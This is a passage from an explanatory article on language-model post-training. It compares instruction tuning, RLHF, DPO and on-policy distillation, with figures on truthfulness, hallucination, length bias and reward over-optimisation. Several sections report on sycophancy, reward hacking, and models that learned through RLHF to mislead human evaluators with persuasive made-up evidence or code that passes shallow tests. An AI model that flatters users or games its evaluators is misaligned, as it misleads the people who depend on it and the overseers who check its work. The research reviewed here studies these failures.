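| InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% | −0.46 | −1.25 |

The plain PPO model did what Schulman hoped for. It abstained on about a third of the questions, and about nine in ten of the answers it gave were true. It was the only model to score above zero. The SFT model abstained on most questions, but only 58% of the answers it gave were true, so abstaining did not filter out its false answers very well.

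InstructGPT gave more false answers with the instruction than without it. It did better with the instruction alone and no example questions, when 49.4% of its answers were true and informative and 18.5% were false. The largest PPO model shows that preference training can produce a model that withholds answers at the right times, but a closely related model did poorly, which suggests that this ability is fragile. The automatic grading is another reason to be cautious about the PPO figures.

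In ordinary use, InstructGPT also sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model learned to do the same. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including one about new sensory experiences. The researchers attribute this to having too few such questions in the training data.

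### Invented facts in closed tasks

In a closed task, such as summarising a document, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that, on customers' prompts of this kind, contractors found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. People often cite these figures as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination.

The paper's comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT leaves out the SFT model in between. OpenAI's announcement gives hallucination rates, combined across model sizes, of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper reports a slightly higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. With either figure, instruction tuning accounts for the whole reduction, and the preference stages reversed part of it.

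A reader of Goldberg's post raised this objection to the idea that imitation causes hallucination and RLHF fixes it. Another reader replied that the SFT model's advantage appeared only at the largest size, and that models trained with PPO were better at following instructions. Both points may matter, but they don't account for the combined rate more than doubling.

The result doesn't refute Schulman's argument, which concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. In a closed task, the contractor and the model have the same text, so a demonstration can't contain facts that only the contractor knows, and imitation should work well, as it did here. One possible reason the preference stages made the model worse is that raters preferred fuller answers and didn't notice some of the invented details. The contractors' demonstrations were short, and a short summary has less room for such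 details.

Whatever the cause of these opposite results, "RLHF reduces hallucination" is too simple even for InstructGPT. Compared with instruction tuning alone, the preference stages made the model less likely to repeat popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA but more likely to add information that wasn't in the source text on closed tasks.

### Why another pipeline lowered the score

In Li and colleagues' pipeline, accuracy on TruthfulQA instead fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of instruction tuning. Several differences could explain why InstructGPT improved.

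The most obvious difference between the studies is the test. Li and colleagues asked each model to pick the correct answer from four or five options, while Ouyang and colleagues had models write their own. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for "I have no comment", so the caution that raised the SFT model's share of true answers in InstructGPT couldn't have helped the models Li and colleagues tested. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%. If a small model starts only slightly above that, tuning can lower its score just by making it worse at the format or biased toward one answer letter.

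The training data differed as well. InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations with truthfulness in mind, while a reply in Anthropic's data was chosen if a rater preferred it to one alternative, whether or not it was true. For PPO, Li and colleagues used a public reward model whose rankings matched people's 69% of the time. It had learned general preferences, and raters comparing two conversational replies may not check the facts in them.

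Model size probably contributed too. Li and colleagues' largest model had seven billion parameters. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave true answers slightly less often than GPT-3 (0.297 against 0.312). Li and colleagues expect the same trends in larger models, but InstructGPT's scores improved with size, which is some reason to doubt this.

No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The two studies' findings on instruction tuning are closer than their headline results. Li and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered accuracy, and in the largest InstructGPT it barely increased the share of answers that were both true and informative. The studies disagree about whether the preference stages then help, and the quality of the comparisons should matter most in those stages.

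### Building accuracy into the comparisons

If raters miss errors, developers can check facts without relying on them. One method is to sample several answers to the same question, split each into separate claims, and check the claims against a reference text. The answers are then paired, the one with the larger share of correct claims is marked as preferred, and the model is trained on the pairs with DPO. Tian and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 in 2023, and the resulting model's biographies and medical answers contained a smaller share of false claims than those of Meta's own RLHF-trained chat model.

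The model writes both answers in such a pair, so the training doesn't force it to state facts it has never seen. One answer is also consistently more accurate than the other, which is often not the case in ordinary comparisons.

The choice of score still matters. Suppose one biography makes five claims, all correct, and another makes 20, of which 18 are correct. The short one has a higher share of correct claims (100% against 90%), but the long one has more of them (18 against 5). If a correct claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 4, the long biography wins by 10 points to 5. If a false claim loses 9 points instead, the long biography scores 0 and loses. Rewarding only the share of correct claims therefore lets a model do well by saying very little, which is the weakness that TruthfulQA's informativeness measure was meant to catch.

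Ordinary preferences can cause the opposite problem. If raters like detail, the policy learns to make more claims, and each added claim could be wrong. When each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance.

Goldberg proposes another way to check the facts, which makes better use of existing demonstrations. The model writes its own answer, and a second model, trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, compares it with the answer a person wrote. Goldberg thinks ordinary supervised training is enough for the second model because it is given both texts. The person does the same work as in instruction tuning, but the demonstration is now used to score the model's answer instead of as a text to copy. A model that lacks the fact gets a low score for guessing,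 whereas imitation would have trained it to produce the answer anyway.

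## Do comparisons capture what people want?

The preference stages had mixed effects on toxicity and truthfulness, but their direct aim is to train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The strongest evidence that this works, and that demonstrations alone fall short, comes from an OpenAI summarisation project that preceded InstructGPT. Later work shows that a model can also win comparisons with answers that are longer, more agreeable or more convincing than they should be.

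### Outdoing the people who wrote the examples

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the short summaries that people often add to their own long posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the team tuned models of several sizes to imitate them. The preference stages then used contractors' choices between pairs of summaries of the same post, and the PPO run covered a million summaries.

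Contractors compared each model's summaries of new posts with the summaries the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation 43% of the time. They preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had also been through the preference stages 61% of the time, and those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way about 70% of the time. A perfect imitator of the posters would win half of these comparisons, so the model trained only by imitation was close to the best that imitation aims for, and both preference-trained models exceeded it.

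The skill also carried over to news articles, although all the human data came from Reddit. On a seven-point scale, contractors rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries above the human-written reference summaries, after a correction for length.

The example summaries were written by Reddit posters, though, not professional summarisers, and OpenAI did not test what spending the same budget on better demonstrations would have achieved. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took about 320 GPU-days. The result shows that comparisons can take a model beyond mediocre examples, but not that they work better than training on good ones.

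### Judging against writing

A model can surpass its demonstrators because choosing the better of two summaries is often easier than writing either. Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to specify with a single correct response, but people can easily compare two attempts.

Suppose the quality of a model's summaries follows a bell curve. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen summary is when a judge picks one from several. The imperfect judge's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality.

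| Summaries to choose from | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.74 |

Training the model towards the chosen summaries raises the average quality of its summaries, even when the judge is imperfect, and the judge never has to write anything. But the calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If a judge consistently mistakes length for quality, choosing among more summaries will also select for length. The advantage also depends on the task. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, it disappeared when judging was as hard as writing.

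### Whose choices they are

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they weren't trained on 69.6% of the time. If each contractor has the same probability $q$ of making the majority's choice on any pair, two of them agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 72.6% when $q$ is about 84%. On this assumption, about one label in six went against the majority, and most comparisons had only one label, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match about 84% of individual labels, so InstructGPT's reward models had more room to improve than the 72.6% agreement rate suggests.

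The majority view also came from a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. They also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The contractors ranked answers to customers' prompts without knowing why the customers wanted them. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The researchers therefore say they aligned the model to these people's preferences, as shaped by OpenAI's instructions, rather than to human values in general.

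Optimisation can also turn a narrow majority into a near-uniform result. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy would multiply the odds of the blunt answer by about $e^{20}$, or several hundred million. A real run stops well short of that, but nothing in the objective keeps the minority's preferred answer available. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can take on the preferences of different groups, since no single model can satisfy everyone.

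### Length bias

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. In one pair that Liu, Shi and Sun take from PRISM, a public set of human feedback, someone asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The preferred answer is more up to date but also longer and more cautious, and a reward model can learn to favour any of these features.

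Length is the best-documented case. In the summarisation project, contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write the longest ones allowed. Controlling for length reduced the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for about a quarter of its margin above 50%. Some of that quarter may reflect better summaries, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

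In a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, a policy trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes learned to write long answers of lower quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as an example of a model exploiting its reward.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and a policy optimised hard against it will eventually produce text outside that range. One Reddit post in the summarisation project came from a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and gets worse from there. Across many summaries, contractors' ratings rose with moderate optimisation and fell with further optimisation.

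Measuring this precisely with human raters would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

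They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In the first formula, $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back at zero when $d = 5$. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak would come at about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

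Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies, so they did not exploit the proxy sooner.

Collecting more comparisons brings quickly diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and reports that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The logarithm itself, which also grows slowly, fits almost equally well.

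Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain a fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, then true quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues infer that there must be another cause, such as errors that grow on unusual text. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which ranks all responses correctly however hard one optimises. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

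### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an error of this kind. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and then looked for its source in existing preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises their finding that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models often chose well-written sycophantic answers. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most such evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm.

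Its own account uses the Bradley–Terry model and the covariance, under the starting model, between the reward and endorsing what the user believes. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing. The covariance is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big),$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average reward. Optimisation initially increases agreement if this is positive, that is, if agreeing responses earn more on average.

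Even a small bias in the data can make the model much more likely to agree with mistaken users. Suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with the user in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy agrees 88% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the update included several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline tests and trials with some users had gone well. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but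 OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

The case shows that optimising for users' approval can produce sycophancy in a major product. The effect may be weaker in the classic RLHF pipeline, where paid contractors judge responses to a stranger's prompt and have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

### Sycophancy before and after the preference stage

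Much of the literature attributes sycophancy to preference training without testing the model as it was before that training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at every stage of training. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a related method, for SmolLM3.

Three existing tests measured sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. In the first, a user disputes the model's correct answer to a mathematical or medical question with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is how often the model abandons its answer. In the second, users describe themselves and their beliefs before asking the model's opinion, and the score is how often the model's opinion matches theirs, so 50% is neutral. In the third, users ask for personal advice, and the score reflects whether the model validates the user, avoids direct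 guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
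| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The instruction-tuned models scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models in every row. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On advice, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the rise.

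On opinions, the 92% figure somewhat overstates the tendency to agree, because even a model with no such tendency would score 50%. Tülu 3's score on that test rose 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained model, with 12.7 points from instruction tuning and 7.2 from DPO. OLMo 3's largest rise came during reinforcement learning, after DPO.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Preferred responses activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families, so the comparisons leaned towards sycophancy. But the instruction-tuning data activated it to a similar degree on average, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as comparisons.

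A study published three months earlier found a larger role for DPO. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly, then challenged the answers with each of 11 replies. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in after DPO, as in the rebuttal test above.

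The difference comes from how OLMo 3's developers built their pairs. In nearly half of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Yet almost none of the data involves a user correcting the model, and Blank and colleagues found no example of sycophantic agreement in it. DPO seems to have amplified whatever differed between the two models' responses. Instruction tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, since it copies the larger model's responses without exaggerating how they differ from the smaller model's.

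The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that OLMo 3 is more sycophantic after DPO and Tülu 3 is less so, though the size of OLMo 3's increase depends heavily on the test. Instruction tuning determines much of a model's sycophancy, and the preference stage can sharply raise or lower it, depending on the preference pairs.

Neither study establishes whether human choices cause sycophancy. Models wrote the responses in OLMo 3's pairs, and in almost all pairs the preferred response was chosen based on model size or a GPT model's judgment. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the instruction-tuning data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that instruction tuning passes on may have come from that earlier training.

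### Convincing the evaluators

If comparisons reward whatever looks right, a policy might learn to hide its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge answers from an instruction-tuned model before and after PPO, so any difference comes from the preference stages. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the correct answer, out of two, to a question about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

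| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs approved, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

PPO barely changed how often the models were actually correct. After PPO, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. The programming model produced less readable code that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

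The story results are now much weaker evidence. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were given none of the story text. A policy could therefore learn to sound convincing even though it had no way to learn to answer correctly.

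The researchers repeated the experiment for the general reward model using full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. In this version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO.

When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full stories therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

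Wen and colleagues defend their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that a reward model that doesn't see the story is like a rater who has no time to read it. This is a fair description of some raters, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits, and a developer who noticed them would normally fix them.

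The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because their evaluators relied on similar ones. The experiment shows that optimising against a shallow check can produce errors that people miss when they rely on similar checks, though the reward was not learned from human comparisons.

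### What the proposed remedies do

Better instructions and closer supervision are the most direct remedy. In an earlier OpenAI project, contractors often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the models' summaries reflected this. For the 2020 project, the team paid about 80 contractors by the hour, trained them, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The resulting models were much better, but the team had also changed other things, including model size and the amount of data. Instructions can also overcorrect, as when InstructGPT's contractors rewarded humility and the model learned to hedge too much.

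A stronger KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't improve the target. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score levelled off earlier, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without a penalty. The effect was like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the instruction-tuned model, which helps preserve that model's faults, including any sycophancy.

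Developers can also train several reward models and trust a response only if all of them score it well. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023, using a setup based on the gold-model experiments. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for differences between the scores, nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling. Both methods did the same for PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because the reward models share some errors.

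A simple calculation shows why shared errors matter. If each of $k$ reward models has error variance $s^2$ and any two have errors with correlation $c$, their average has error variance

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts the variance of their errors by 80% if the errors are independent, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If all five models were trained on comparisons from raters who like long or agreeable answers, they will all give those answers high scores.

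AI feedback based on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, can make the criterion explicit and apply it to far more pairs than people could read. Its effect on sycophancy varies. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on the half of OLMo 3's pairs judged by a GPT model raised the rate of giving in by less than half as much as training on the full dataset, and Tülu 3's rate fell slightly after training on GPT-judged pairs. These judges weren't applying a principle against sycophancy, and the smaller effect may instead be due to the variety of models that wrote the answers. AI judges can also mistake style for substance, as GPT-4o did when it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's mostly wrong mathematics answers.

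## Is instruction tuning still the first stage?

The classic pipeline puts instruction tuning first and preference training last. Most recipes published since 2024 still start with instruction tuning, but some developers skip it, and others return to it after reinforcement learning to train a model on its own best answers. The role of preference optimisation has shrunk more. In InstructGPT it made up all the training after the demonstrations, whereas in a 2026 recipe it may be one stage of eight, or be confined to one specialist model out of twelve.

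### Rewards a program can check

*Tülu 3* (2024) added a third kind of training to instruction tuning and DPO, and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program replaces the reward model. It extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known one, or runs tests on code, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Length and flattery don't affect this check, but the method works only where a program can check whether a response is correct.

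Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says its three training stages used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The instruction set is about 80 times the size of InstructGPT's, and other models, including GPT-4o, generated most of it. The preference stage made the model much better at chat and also improved other skills. The last stage, a small run, improved core skills such as mathematics while the rest stayed about the same.

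In 2025, Olmo 3 kept instruction tuning as the first stage. Some experimental versions were trained without demonstrations, an approach DeepSeek had made famous at the start of that year.

### Skipping the first stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, had no instruction tuning. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO with one rule that rewarded correct answers and another that rewarded putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The model became strong at reasoning even though, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out, it was given no examples of reasoning to imitate.

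This fills a gap in InstructGPT's experiments, since Ouyang and colleagues never reported running PPO from plain GPT-3. Reinforcement learning can work from a base model if the model sometimes solves the problems by itself and a program can check its answers. The rule about tags also helped stabilize the output format, for which Chu and colleagues had needed instruction tuning.

However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly English and Chinese. The two rules would not have discouraged it, because the checker could not detect what a person would notice at once, and a correct answer earned the same reward whether the explanation before it was clear or a muddle of English and Chinese.

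For the second model, R1, DeepSeek therefore restored a supervised start and then alternated the two kinds of training:

1. DeepSeek tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to Lambert, these came from R1-Zero, after heavy filtering.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with rule-based rewards that now included one for keeping to a single language.
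3. The resulting model wrote many answers, and DeepSeek kept the best. It mixed them with material on writing and other general tasks, for a total of about 800,000 examples, and used these for another round of instruction tuning.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checkable reasoning problems with learned preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1's training uses instruction tuning twice, and both times much of the text it learned to imitate came from models trained with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations that prepared R1 for reinforcement learning depended on an earlier model trained without such demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats R1's recipe as the usual pipeline run twice. It finds a similar order in Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on worked reasoning, then with reinforcement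 learning on checkable tasks, then in a "fusion" stage, and finally with more general reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning needs instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because its training used no human preferences. R1's training used them only in the last stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that learned preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

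### Specialists that train one student

By 2026, developers wanted a single model to write software, search the web, operate office tools and hold a conversation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest open model of that generation, explains that when a model trains on everything at once, each task contributes only a few examples to any update as the number of tasks grows. If the model trains on one task after another instead, later stages can erode what earlier ones taught.

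Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and then combine the specialists' skills in one model, the student. Lambert credits the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with the first account of the modern version of this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe similar methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a method that keeps a longer chain of stages and uses the model's own earlier versions as the teachers.

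| Model | Main stages, in order | Where preferences come in |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Instruction tuning; specialists; distillation | A language model grades helpfulness and safety against written criteria |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Instruction tuning; verifiable rewards; more than ten specialists; two rounds of distillation | RLHF for the chat specialist, and as part of the instruction-following specialist's training |
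| GLM-5 | Instruction tuning; reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agents, then general quality; distillation | The general-quality stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning; distillation from more than ten of them | A model that judges answers against written criteria |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists; distillation | Separate specialists for human preference and for safety |

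In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* described instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation as the "standard paradigm". It attributed essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments, not to new algorithms.

The classic reward model has also changed. DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped the reward model that outputs a single number and trained the policy itself to act as the judge. They report that this needs only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA's team kept RLHF but found that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, which Gao and colleagues had not seen in their 2022 experiments. In response, the team used a much larger reward model that reasons about a pair of responses before scoring them. This reward model started from Nemotron's instruction-tuned model, so the preference stage still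 depends on instruction tuning in one of the ways it did in InstructGPT.

These recipes also use preferences before any preference stage. For Nemotron's chat demonstrations, GLM-5 wrote several candidate answers and a reward model picked the best one. Conversely, GLM-5's general reinforcement learning stage uses demonstrations written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

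### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. In its ordinary form, a teacher model writes answers and the student imitates them, which is instruction tuning with a model as the author. In on-policy distillation, the student does the writing:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. Software sends the response to the teacher for that subject, for example the mathematics specialist.
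3. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes the probability it would have given to each token in the student's response.
4. Each token gets a score, and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
5. The student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

The score for the token $y_t$, after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, is

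$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the score is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. The score's average over tokens sampled from the student is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The method therefore minimises reverse KL, as RLHF does, but its target is another model rather than the SFT model reweighted by reward.

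A 1,000-token response gets 1,000 scores this way, compared with one in ordinary reinforcement learning. The student also needs fewer attempts per prompt, because its answers don't have to be compared with one another. Nemotron's developers sampled 16 responses per prompt during reinforcement learning and one during distillation, and GLM-5's developers went from 32 to one. DeepSeek-V4's developers compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one the student generated, which makes the updates less noisy. MiMo-V2-Flash's default formula adds the token scores to an ordinary reward for the whole answer.

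On-policy distillation doesn't fit the old division between instruction tuning and RLHF. It doesn't use the demonstrations of instruction tuning or need the human comparisons of RLHF, although some of its teachers may have been trained with either method.

### What the student picks up

NVIDIA's team tested Nemotron 3 Ultra after each stage. The table shows part of the results, where higher is better.

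| Test | Instruction tuning | Verifiable rewards | After distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service (TauBench) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Not making up answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
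| Hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

These figures count against the view that instruction tuning produces nearly all of the improvement, at least for a model that has to take actions as well as converse. In competitive programming, instruction tuning had already brought the model close to its final score, but in customer service it had not. The largest change is in made-up answers. Developers trained the specialist for that area with a reward for abstaining when unsure, and adjusted the reward during training to balance accuracy against made-up answers. The result fits Schulman's argument, though this kind of score can also rise because a model abstains too often.

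Distillation closed only 17% of the gap between the student and the reasoning specialist on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA attributes this to the specialist's training on a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student never saw. The teacher can score only what the student writes, so distillation, like PPO, can't pass on a line of reasoning that the student never attempts.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this limit with artificial tasks. All four student models went from almost no correct answers to more than 95% when the teacher had a procedure they lacked, but none got beyond about 30% when the teacher had facts they lacked. In the tests of facts, the teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, but the student still spread its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish.

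Nemotron's developers used the obvious remedy, instruction tuning. Before distillation, they briefly trained the student to imitate data from the specialists' own training. After distillation, the student's score on GDPval, a test of professional office work, had risen from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up, but only to 35.3 without the warm-up. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warm-up and to 33.0 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

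The teacher also has to resemble the student. *MOPD* (2026), a later paper on the method, used a stronger outside model as the mathematics teacher in place of a specialist that shared the student's origin. Training became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

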